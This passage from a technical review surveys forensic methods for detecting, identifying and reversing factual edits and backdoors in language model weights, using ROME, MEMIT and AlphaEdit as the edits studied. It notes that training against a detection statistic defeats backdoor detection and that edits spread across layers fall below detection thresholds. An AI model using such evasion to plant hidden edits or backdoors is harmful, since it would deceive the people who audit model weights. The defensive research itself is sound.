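An update can be detectable even if it is weaker than the strongest noise direction. But just above the detection threshold, its singular value barely exceeds the noise, and the recovered directions are inaccurate. The output direction is always recovered more accurately here because it has fewer dimensions. In a ROME edit, the output direction encodes the new object and the input direction encodes the subject, so the object should be easier to recover.

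Edits are far harder to detect without the original matrix. In the earlier bfloat16 example, subtracting the base model left only rounding noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.000018. For that noise, the same formula gives a detection threshold of about 0.0015, more than 500 times lower than the threshold without the original. However, rounding would already have erased most of an edit that weak.

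If an update has several directions, each has to exceed the threshold on its own to be detected. If an editor splits a change of strength 2 evenly between five layers, each matrix receives an update of strength 0.4, which would be undetectable in this example. MEMIT spreads its edits in roughly this way.

Real edits seem to fall near the threshold or moderately above it. Li and Chu's norms give estimated strengths of about 2 for one MEMIT edit in Llama 2 7B and about 4 for one ROME edit. In a noise matrix with the same norm and dimensions as Llama 2's (4,096 × 11,008), the largest singular value would be about 2.9. The ROME edit would raise it to about 4.6, and the MEMIT edit to only about 3.1.

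### Trained matrices have strong directions of their own

The theorem assumes that the noise has no singular values beyond its edge. Training breaks this assumption because it builds strong directions into a matrix. An edit might be well above the noise threshold and still be weaker than a dozen learned directions. The examiner would see several large singular values without knowing which, if any, came from an editor.

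The strong directions can also mix with the edit. Suppose that the original matrix has one strong piece, and an editor adds another of the same strength at an angle to it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 3\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4.08&1.44\\1.44&1.92\end{pmatrix}$$

The original piece points along (1, 0) and the edit along (0.6, 0.8). Their sum has singular values of 4.8 and 1.2, and its strongest piece points along (2, 1), halfway between the original and the edit. The edit has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with this piece and 0.45 with the weaker one, so neither piece is the edit. An examiner who saw only the sum could split it into an "original" and an "update" in infinitely many other ways.

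The theorem also assumes that the update's directions are independent of the matrix. An editing method computes them from the model's own keys and values, so they could line up with the trained structure or avoid it. The noise threshold is therefore a useful reference point, but it can't give the error rate on a real checkpoint.

### Where the update ends up among the singular pieces

*Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much real edits mix with the original matrix. Youssef and colleagues later extended the work to other editors and presented it at ICLR 2026 as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*.

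The experiments used ROME on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, starting from a clean model each time, so every edited matrix contains exactly one edit. The facts came from 31 CounterFact relations, such as mother tongue and place of birth. Each relation contributed 100 successful edits, for a total of 3,100 per model.

To find which parts of the edited matrix contain the edit, they took the matrix's SVD and compared each rank-one component with the true update. All the rows of a rank-one matrix are multiples of one vector, so each comparison is a single cosine similarity between two directions. The table shows the average similarities for the five components with the largest singular values.

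| Singular piece | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece of the edited matrix is almost always the edit. In GPT-J, the edit is mostly shared between the top two pieces, much as in the toy example. In Llama 3, no single piece closely resembles the edit on average.

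Although the figures for Llama 3 are low, the edit still lies mostly within the matrix's strong directions. The pieces are at right angles to one another, so for any one edit their squared similarities add up to at most 1, and the sum for a group of pieces is the share of the update's direction that the group contains. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, this share is about 89% for the top two pieces in GPT-J and 78% for the top fifteen in Llama 3. Fifteen random directions out of 4,096 would contain about 0.4%. The edit's position among Llama 3's top pieces varies. For the second piece, the standard deviation was 0.35, nearly as large as the average, so that piece was probably close to the update in some edits and unrelated to it in others.

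This explains why deleting the strongest pieces can often undo an edit, but it isn't a detection test. Computing the similarity requires the true update, which the examiner doesn't have, and every matrix has a strongest piece whether or not anyone edited it.

### Row similarity works only when the signs agree

Youssef and colleagues also tested a statistic that needs only the suspect matrix. It is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of different rows:

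$$\text{pcs}(W) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(w_i, w_j)$$

They list the matrices with one row per neuron (6,400 × 1,600 for GPT-2 XL), so their rows are the columns of W in the notation used so far. A ROME edit therefore adds a multiple of the same vector, v\* − Wk, to every row, and each multiple is proportional to the corresponding entry of C⁻¹k.

If most of the multiples have the same sign, the edit pulls most rows in the same direction. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose similarity is 0.8. Adding it to the first and subtracting it from the second gives (2, 1) and (−1, 0), whose similarity is −0.89. In a large matrix where a share p of the rows moves one way, the product of two rows' signs averages about (2p − 1)². This is 0.36 when p is 80% and zero when p is 50%, because the positive and negative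 pairs then cancel.

In both GPT models, more than 80% of the update's rows pointed the same way, while in Llama 3 the split was about even. The row similarities followed suit:

| Model | Unedited matrix | Edited matrices, averages by relation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.000091 | 0.0055 to 0.0179 |
| GPT-J | 0.000194 | 0.0016 to 0.0053 |
| Llama 3 | About 0 | Within 0.0000005 of 0 |

Youssef and colleagues report the largest increases for facts about twin cities in GPT-2 XL, at more than 175-fold, and for facts about what something was named after in GPT-J, at more than 25-fold. For the relations with the smallest increases, the edited average was about 61 times the unedited value in GPT-2 XL and 8.5 times in GPT-J.

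A few extreme edits seem to have inflated the GPT-J maximum. For the named-after relation, the standard deviation was 0.025, almost five times the average. A single edit among the hundred with a similarity of about 0.25 would account for both figures. Such an edit could be one of the oversized updates that ROME's original code occasionally produces. Most relations in GPT-J had averages near 0.002, about ten times the unedited value.

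The failure on Llama 3 probably comes from the extra linear projection in its feed-forward layers. Reversing the sign of a neuron's weights in both that projection and the down-projection leaves the model's output unchanged, so training doesn't favor either sign. About half the entries of C⁻¹k should then be positive and half negative. GPT-2 and GPT-J don't have this symmetry. Their activation function returns a small negative number for most negative inputs and can return a large positive number for positive inputs, which makes the keys lopsided. If this explanation is right, the statistic should also fail on Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which have the same kind of feed-forward layer as Llama.

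Squaring the cosines before averaging would stop the cancellation. But the result would depend only on the singular values of the matrix after scaling each row to length 1, so the model's own strong directions would again make an edit harder to detect. Row similarity works on the GPT models because it measures the matrix along one direction fixed in advance, the unweighted sum of the scaled rows, and this sum is very small in an unedited matrix.

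### Counting changes in the output

Another test from the same work measures behaviour instead of the weights' geometry. Youssef and colleagues deleted the strongest k pieces of a matrix, for every k from 0 to 15, and had each of the sixteen models continue 100 random Wikipedia passages, unrelated to the edited facts, by five tokens. They then counted how many different continuations each passage received.

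| Model | Unedited matrix | Edited matrix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.37 | 2.46 |
| Llama 3 | 1.36 | 1.84 |

The lowest possible count is 1, when every version gives the same continuation. An unedited matrix produced about 0.4 continuations per passage beyond the first in both GPT-J and Llama 3, while an edited matrix produced 1.46 in GPT-J and 0.84 in Llama 3. Edited matrices also gave higher counts in GPT-2 XL. Unlike row similarity, this test shows at least some difference between edited and unedited matrices in Llama 3.

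Youssef and colleagues suggest that edited matrices change more because the edited fact is artificially prominent in them. But a perfectly targeted edit would not affect unrelated passages, so removing it cleanly would not change their continuations either. The extra changes must come from the edit's side effects or from parts of the original matrix removed with it. An editor with fewer side effects might therefore be harder to detect. The experiment covered only ROME. A test that stops at fifteen pieces would probably miss many AlphaEdit edits, because the same researchers had to delete hundreds or even thousands of pieces to undo AlphaEdit's changes.

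### The missing error rates

Youssef and colleagues report averages and standard deviations for the row-similarity and output-change tests, but no threshold for calling a matrix edited and no false-positive or false-negative rates. The difference between 1.84 and 1.36 is convincing only if the count varies little between unedited matrices, and each model in these experiments had only one original version.

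False alarms matter more when the examiner doesn't know which layer to test. Llama 3 8B has 32 down-projections. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of unedited matrices and the errors were independent, it would flag at least one layer in about 28% of unedited models. Running the output-change test on every layer would also require comparing 481 versions of the model, one intact and fifteen for each layer.

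Published models may have been fine-tuned, merged or compressed, all of which change the weights. Fine-tuning that moved most of a matrix's rows in a similar direction would raise the row similarity without any factual edit. Before relying on these tests, an examiner would need to know their false-alarm rates on a varied collection of such models.

The examiner can estimate the test's miss rate without the original by making known edits to normal-looking layers of the suspect checkpoint and counting how many the test misses. To estimate the false alarm rate, they can run the test on other releases from the same model family that they have good reason to believe are unedited.

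### Most other weight tests need a reference

Several tools from 2026 look for tampering in the weights. "Weights-only" usually means that they don't run the suspect model, but they may still need its original. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding the secret phrase that activates a backdoor. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. The highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

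That result also depended on a second reference. Token rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score reflected the base model rather than the fine-tuning. Khilar corrected for this by comparing each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. If strong directions inherited from the base are this misleading after subtraction, they should be at least as misleading without it. Zhong and Raghunathan's detection rates also became erratic when they used only the fine-tuned weights.

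*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also applies SVD to the difference between the suspect model's matrices and a reference model's. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a forensic procedure that skips its spectral and row-outlier checks if no trusted checkpoint is available. One remaining check counts neurons whose weights are mostly tiny. A ROME edit changes nearly every entry of a matrix by a small amount, and there is no obvious reason it would create such neurons.

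An adapter released as a separate file is much easier to check because the file contains the low-rank update itself. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that simple norm statistics perfectly separated backdoored from clean LoRA adapters in its test set. Once a developer merges the adapter into the weights, the examiner has to find the update inside a full matrix.

Outside factual editing, *Cleave* (2026) reports a weight audit that checks whether a model's safety guardrails have been removed. In a survey of 44 public checkpoints, the audit separated every tampered model from the benign ones.

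In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that switches off some of the weights in an edited matrix. The mask reversed 80% of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to train it and more than 70% of others, which suggests that edits to very different facts depend on some of the same weights. An examiner could apply such a mask to a suspect checkpoint and see whether its answers change more than an unedited model's do. This would still need testing on unedited models, since switching off weights can also change answers that nobody edited.

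No weight test can rule out every kind of tampering. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. The proofs apply to particular kinds of network and to attackers far more careful than someone running ROME with its default settings. A less sophisticated attacker can also defeat a known test. When Khilar trained backdoored models with an added penalty on the detection statistic, the test no longer ranked a trigger token first in any of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

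## Reading and undoing an edit from the edited matrix

Youssef and colleagues propose one method for identifying what an edit changed in a suspect matrix and another for undoing the change. Both assume that the examiner has the edited model, but neither the original matrix nor any part of the edited fact.

### Training a model to name the new object

Their reading method, EditScope, varies the down-projection matrix from one training example to the next instead of the text. The text is always the same five invented tokens, which have random vectors and no meaning. For each example, the researchers insert a matrix that contains one known edit, run the tokens through the model, and adjust a single layer to make the model output that edit's new object. When they train the edited layer itself, they adjust everything in it except the edited matrix.

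ROME's formula may explain why meaningless input is enough. A ROME edit shifts the output for every key it affects along the same line, and that line encodes the new object. The key q that the five tokens produce can therefore produce this shift even if q is unrelated to the edited subject. Training only has to find a q that gives a large enough shift for most edits.

This would also explain why accuracy was high when the researchers trained the edited layer or an earlier one, and fell as they moved to later layers. Training a later layer can't change q, so it can only use whatever shift the random tokens produce.

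The training set had 600 ROME edits from 20 CounterFact relations, and another 100 edits determined when to stop training. One test used 300 new edits from the same relations, and the other used 330 edits from 11 relations absent from training. The table gives the share of new objects that EditScope named correctly, averaged over five runs. It includes r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME's code.

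| Model | ROME, same relations | ROME, unseen relations | r-ROME, same relations | r-ROME, unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 | 96.5% | 91.2% | 94.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

The objects of an unseen relation may still have appeared in training. Five of the CounterFact relations have languages as objects, and several others have cities, so the model could have learned to output "Italian" from a different relation. Youssef and colleagues also built a more varied set of edits from Yago, a public knowledge base, with objects such as film directors and rivers. Accuracy dropped slightly on this set, which they attribute to the longer names.

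### Which editors EditScope can read

Youssef and colleagues trained EditScope again for each of three other editors, this time adjusting only the layer just before the edited ones.

| Editor and model | Same relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT, Mistral | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
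| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 2.8% | 0.1% |

They think the Mistral result might improve with better training settings. They attribute the failure on AlphaEdit to its edits being less overfitted, which makes the new object less prominent in the weights. The object must still be there, because the model produces it when given the right question, but an unrelated input does not bring it out.

AlphaEdit's projection may contribute to this failure. The projection removes the directions that ordinary keys use most, which are probably also the directions that different subjects' keys share. Without those directions, there may be no single q that activates the updates for hundreds of subjects. If so, EditScope would work poorly on AlphaEdit even when an edit was strongly overfitted.

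### Guessing the relation

A new object such as "English" could belong to many facts. To narrow them down, Youssef and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the relation from a ROME-edited matrix. They reduced each matrix to 50 numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most. They then fitted a logistic regression to 50 edits per relation and tested it on another 50.

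| Number of relations | Chance | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 5 | 20% | 90% | 92% | 79% |
| 15 | 7% | 76% | 73% | 44% |
| 30 | 4% | 65% | 57% | 27% |

The classifier may be recognising the kind of object as much as the relation. With 15 relations from Yago instead of CounterFact, accuracy rose to 92% on GPT-2 XL, 84% on GPT-J and 74% on Llama 3. Yago's relations have more distinctive objects, such as airport codes and biological taxa. In CounterFact, someone's mother tongue and the language of a newspaper can both be "French".

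Even if both predictions are right, the examiner knows only that the edit changed someone's mother tongue to English, and still needs to find the subject. They could ask the suspect model for the mother tongue of many people and check the ones for whom it answers "English". This is a much smaller search than checking every fact about everyone.

### What "without the original" means

EditScope and the relation classifier don't use the original matrix when run on a new one. But the researchers made every training matrix by editing the same original model separately each time. An examiner who can make such a training set already has the original matrix and could subtract it from the suspect one.

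Someone who received only the 600 training matrices could also closely reconstruct the original by averaging them. The average equals the original plus the average update. If the updates were orthogonal and equally strong, the average update would have 1/√600, or about 4%, of the norm of a single edit. Real updates overlap somewhat, so the error would be larger. The relation classifier effectively subtracts this estimate of the original, because PCA normally begins by subtracting the average example. EditScope can do something similar, since the original matrix's contribution to the output is the same in every training example and the trained layer can treat it as a constant.

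If the original is unavailable, adding known edits to the suspect checkpoint and training on the resulting matrices is unlikely to help. Every matrix would also contain the unknown edit, so the model trained on them would learn to ignore it. Training on edits to a different language model is also unlikely to help, because the two language models represent subjects and objects differently.

EditScope would be most useful to a developer who keeps the original private. The developer could train the layer once and give it to others, who could then check copies of the model for edits. They would still need to know which model layer to examine and roughly which editor to expect. They would also need a separate test for whether the matrix contains an edit, because EditScope outputs an object for any matrix. It also gives only one answer per matrix, so it can't list the contents of a batch of 1,000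 edits.

### Undoing an edit by deleting the strongest pieces

The method for reversing edits comes much closer to working without the original. It takes the SVD of the edited matrix, deletes the k strongest pieces and puts the rest back into the model:

$$\tilde W_k = \sum_{i>k}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value, and uᵢ and vᵢ are its singular vectors. This bottom-rank approximation requires no training and no information about the edited fact. It relies on the edit being concentrated in the components with the largest singular values, and it deletes any original knowledge those components contained.

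Youssef and colleagues tested 310 ROME edits, ten from each of 31 relations. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of cases in which the original model's prediction came back, and the second is the share in which the edited prediction remained.

| Pieces deleted | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 1% / 100% | 1% / 100% |
| 1 | 87% / 7% | 32% / 61% | 5% / 95% | 32% / 63% |
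| 2 | 88% / 5% | 73% / 7% | 28% / 66% | 52% / 43% |
| 5 | 91% / 2% | 77% / 3% | 67% / 20% | 57% / 34% |
| 10 | 94% / 2% | 78% / 3% | 77% / 9% | 63% / 27% |
| 15 | 94% / 1% | 79% / 2% | 80% / 6% | 63% / 25% |

The results match where the updates lie in each matrix. Deleting one piece restores most answers in GPT-2 XL, and deleting two restores most in GPT-J. Llama 3 improves gradually, as its edit is spread over more pieces.

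The best results with k up to 15 were 94.5% on GPT-2 XL, 80.0% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9% on Qwen2.5. The researchers found the best k by comparing the outputs with the original model's, which an examiner couldn't do. For ROME this matters little, because any k from 10 to 15 gives nearly the same result.

These percentages are based only on the next token, which can make a reversal look better or worse than it is. GPT-J originally continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São", and after an edit and its reversal, with "the north of the country". Both continuations begin with "the", so this counts as a success, although the location is different. GPT-2 XL's original output for David Beckham was "soccer player", and its output after reversal was "footballer", which counts as a failure.

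Youssef and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the original model and the edited model, before and after reversal. On GPT-2 XL, the divergence fell from 6.04 after editing to 0.009 after 15 deletions, so the reversed model was nearly indistinguishable from the original on these prompts. On Qwen2.5, it fell from 8.99 to 1.53, with a standard deviation of 3.15. A standard deviation about twice the mean suggests that many edits were almost completely reversed while others hardly changed, which fits the quarter of edits that survived.

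### Other editors need more deletions

For editors that change several matrices, the researchers deleted the same number of pieces from each. The next table gives the best reversal accuracy, with the number of deleted pieces in brackets.

| Editor and model | One fact | 1,000 facts in one batch | 1,000 facts in ten batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 74% (1) | – | – |
| MEND, GPT-J | 71% (1) | – | – |
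| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81% (750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% (105) | 59% (125) |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) | 49% (565) |
| MEMIT, Mistral | 75% (54) | 67% (490) | – |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% (475) | 81% (550) | 81% (465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 64% (2,162) | 63% (1,065) | 62% (1,165) |

No single number of deletions suits every editor. With MEND on GPT-J, deleting one piece removed almost all the edits, and deleting a second lowered reversal accuracy from 71% to 11%. With MEMIT on Mistral, deleting eight pieces removed only about 10% of the edits. An examiner who doesn't know which editor was used therefore can't rely on a fixed k, and would find it hard to tell when to stop without the original answers.

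Llama 3's down-projections have at most 4,096 pieces, so the best result for a single AlphaEdit edit required deleting more than half of them from each of five matrices. Youssef and colleagues suggest that the projection makes these edits less pronounced, which keeps them out of the strongest pieces. But after so many deletions, the old answer may return simply because the edited layers no longer do much and the other layers supply the fact. Reversing one edit also took about twice as many deletions as reversing 1,000, which is odd. Accuracy probably varies little over a wide range of k, which would make the best k largely a matter of chance.

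The researchers tested general abilities after reversal only for ROME on Llama 3 with 15 pieces deleted. On six language-understanding tasks, the reversed models did about as well as the edited ones, and their scores varied less. This is encouraging for small deletions, but it doesn't show what happens when thousands of pieces are deleted. The test also compared the reversed models only with the edited ones, so it wouldn't reveal damage that the edits caused and the reversal failed to repair.

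Removing an edit is easier than recovering the original answer. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5, the best setting left 6% of the edited answers in place but restored the original answer in only 55% of cases, so about 39% of the prompts produced something else. Fine-tuning can also remove an edit without restoring the original answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a model that was edited to answer "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris" and answered "London" after fine-tuning erased the edit. The paper reports that models often output a common word of a similar kind in such cases.

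### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the strongest pieces removes useful corrections along with malicious edits. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reverse only chosen edits. They assume that a detector has already supplied the subjects and relations of those edits.

Their method keeps the strongest pieces but multiplies each entry of their singular vectors by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It then stretches each vector back to its original length. For example, gates of 1 and 0.5 turn the vector (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.4), which becomes about (0.83, 0.55) after stretching. Each piece keeps its strength but points in a different direction.

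Jiang and colleagues use the bottom-rank approximation as a substitute for the missing original. They train the gates so that the model's predictions for the chosen facts match those of the approximation, with a penalty for disturbing tokens other than the subject's last token. For editors that change several layers, they start with the highest layer and work down.

In a test with ROME on GPT-2 XL, the gated method preserved the model's answer for 74% of the edits that the researchers wanted to keep, compared with 21% when they deleted the strongest pieces outright. However, a baseline that edited the chosen facts again preserved 85%. If deleting the strongest pieces doesn't bring back the original answer, training the gates to imitate the result is unlikely to do so either.

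### One mask for many edits

The shared mask that Holmov and colleagues trained is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. They multiplied the mask and the matrix entry by entry, so a zero in the mask sets the weight at that position to zero. As in EditScope, they swapped many edited matrices in and out during training, but here the same mask had to work for all of them.

Training optimises the mask to make the old object more probable than the new one and to keep the model's predictions close to the original model's, with a penalty for switching off more than 10% of the weights. Training therefore requires the original model and the old answers, but applying the trained mask to another edited copy of the same model requires neither.

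For ROME, the researchers trained on 3,000 separate edits and tested on 1,700 others from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they trained on one batch of 1,000 facts and tested on another. In the table, "reversed" means the old object became more probable than the new one. The last column is stricter and requires the original model's top prediction to return.

| Editor and model | Weights switched off | Training edits reversed | Test edits reversed | Original top prediction, test edits |
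|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

The paper reports that the mask reverses over 70% of test edits, but the rate for ROME on Qwen2.5 is slightly lower. On ten relations not used to train the mask, it reversed 77% of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama 3.2. For MEMIT, the mask covered only the last edited layer, leaving the changes in the other layers in place. This may be enough because MEMIT uses the last layer to supply whatever the lower layers did not.

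In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the weights that the mask switched off were ones that ROME had changed a lot, and the average change across all the switched-off weights was about a tenth of the average for the whole matrix. Switching off a weight that ROME barely changed mostly removes part of the original matrix, so the mask must work partly by weakening what the layer did before the edit.

A comparison with simpler pruning supports this reading. Setting the largest 40% of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix to zero, or the largest 50% in Llama 3.2's, reversed about 90% of edits. Restoring the original values at the same positions reversed far fewer, even though this also removes the edit's changes there. Weakening an edited layer can therefore bring back an old answer without precisely removing the edit.

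The mask's effect on perplexity for ordinary text varied. On GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. On Llama 3.2, MEMIT edits raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further to 12.5.

### Do edits overwrite old facts or suppress them?

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them. They attribute this to the edited layer, which emits an unusually strong signal for the new object that later attention layers pass on at the expense of the old one. They measured how much each part of the model contributed to the relevant object's score. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward contribution at the edited layer was 35 times its normal size, and contributions from attention rose sharply in later layers. The mask removed both peaks. Later feed-forward layers behaved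 much as they had before the edit.

There is good evidence that the old fact usually survives in the edited model. It comes back when researchers delete strong components of the matrix or switch off some of its weights, and sometimes when they only change the prompt. In an example from *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), an edited Llama 3 model answered a question about the US president with the new name, but went back to its original answer when the researchers added "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" to the question. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that a strong edit at one layer can override the other layers.

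The claim that edits work by hijacking attention is less well supported. According to the ROME paper, attention in an unedited model already carries a subject's remembered properties to the end of the prompt. A stronger signal from the edited layer would therefore increase the attention contributions even if attention were working as usual.

Holmov and colleagues also tried to make new ROME edits with the mask in place, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to mean that edits need the masked weights. But ROME calculates its update as if all of it will take effect, so switching off part of the matrix would make the update miss its target whether or not edits need those particular weights. An editor that allowed for the mask might do better, and more than a third of the edits succeeded even without that adjustment.

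If old facts survive the edit, ROME and MEMIT are poor tools for removing private information. Sun and colleagues' attack on a deleted phone number needed the weights from before and after the edit. But someone who knows whose number to ask for might be able to recover it from the edited model alone, by removing a few components of the edited matrix and asking again.

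## Detecting edited facts from hidden states and outputs

An examiner who suspects that a particular fact has been edited can ask the model about it and study how it answers. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, defined this as the task of classifying whether a model's answer about a given fact comes from its original training or from a later edit.

### A small classifier for edited facts

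The method gives the model a prompt such as "The city where the Eiffel Tower is located is" and records two kinds of features. One is the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's final token, where the model has combined information about the subject and the relation. The other is the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token, which show how confident the model is.

An AdaBoost classifier then labels the fact as edited or unedited. AdaBoost trains a series of decision trees, gives more weight to examples that earlier trees misclassified, and combines the trees' votes.

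The experiments covered every combination of two models (GPT-2 XL and GPT-J), four editors (ROME, MEMIT and the hypernetwork editors MEND and MALMEN) and two datasets (zsRE and CounterFact), for a total of 16 settings. In each setting, the researchers edited 1,000 facts, one at a time with ROME and MEND and all at once with MEMIT and MALMEN. They kept only the edits that made the new object the top prediction for a paraphrase of the editing prompt, which left between 127 and 878 edits per setting. They also used paraphrases for detection, since an examiner wouldn't know the editor's wording.

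The classifier trained on just 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table shows its F1 score in percent, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts it flagged).

| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
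| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

In the control, the researchers used the same facts but took the features from the unedited model. The scores near 50% show that the classifier wasn't just recognising which facts they had chosen to edit.

Half of the test facts were edited, so a classifier that labeled every fact as edited would have an F1 score of 66.7%. ROME and MEMIT edits are clearly detectable by this standard, but several scores for MEND and MALMEN are no higher than 66.7%.

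For MEND edits on CounterFact, probabilities alone worked better than both features together, scoring 76.5% on GPT-J and 73.0% on GPT-2 XL. However, the precision and recall behind these scores imply that the classifier also flagged 55% and 59% of the unedited facts as edited. MEND raised the model's confidence in unedited facts too, which makes them hard to separate from edited ones. MALMEN raised confidence the least. Youssef and colleagues note that hypernetwork editors mostly change the last few layers, while ROME and MEMIT change middle layers.

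*Has this Fact been Edited?* reports that a simpler classifier on GPT-J's hidden states detected ROME and MEMIT edits better at the second-to-last layer than at the last. On CounterFact, its score was 90% compared with 85% for ROME, and 72% compared with 67% for MEMIT. Edited facts became distinguishable at or shortly after the edited layer.

The method needs little training data. With probabilities as the only feature, ten training examples were enough to reach 94.5% for ROME and 86.0% for MEMIT on GPT-J and zsRE. Using ten probabilities instead of 1,000 usually lowered the score by only a few points, so the method could also work on models behind an interface that reports the most likely tokens.

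### Detection in a different model or dataset

An examiner usually has no list of known edits in the suspect model to train a classifier on, but can edit a related model and train on those edits. To test this, Youssef and colleagues trained classifiers on edited copies of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, then applied them to edited copies of instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They also trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The column headings give the test dataset.

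| Editor and model family | Same dataset: zsRE | Same dataset: CounterFact | Other dataset: zsRE | Other dataset: CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 91.1 | 92.5 | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 79.4 | 79.1 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| MALMEN, GPT-J | 75.9 | 69.6 | 63.7 | 25.9 |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 95.0 | 91.6 | 84.5 | 90.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 71.4 | 77.2 | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| MALMEN, GPT-2 XL | 75.5 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 6.8 |

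The classifiers for ROME and MEMIT transferred well to the tuned models but lost some accuracy on a new dataset. The 6.8% for MALMEN means the classifier missed more than nine in ten edits. The researchers edited the models after instruction tuning, so these results don't show whether an edit remains detectable if someone fine-tunes the model afterwards.

Each classifier was also trained on edits from the editor it had to detect, an advantage that a real examiner may lack. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise reports that a small classifier could detect ROME and MEMIT edits from outputs and internal representations.

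### Why edited answers are so confident

Much of this confidence comes from how ROME and MEMIT search for a new value. Both reduce −log P(o′), where P(o′) is the probability of the new object. The derivative of this loss with respect to the new object's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is P(o′) − 1, so the search keeps raising the probability until it reaches 1 or something else stops the search.

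Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, but the same words have many continuations in ordinary text, while an edit has only one correct continuation. If half the pretraining sentences that begin "The Space Needle is in" continue with "Seattle" and the rest with something else, the best prediction gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.5.

Holmov and colleagues found that the original GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, while the edited model gave the new answers 0.866 after ROME edits and 0.614 after MEMIT edits. In Llama 3.2, they report a rise from about 0.00002 to 0.0002 for ROME. These values seem too low for successful edits and may reflect a problem with how the researchers matched answers to tokens.

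The confidence also spreads to questions that have a different answer. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, call this "Editing Overfit". After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. The table shows the average probability that GPT-J gave to the new object on three kinds of question where that object was the wrong answer.

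| Editor | Multi-step question | Same subject, other relation | Same relation, other subject |
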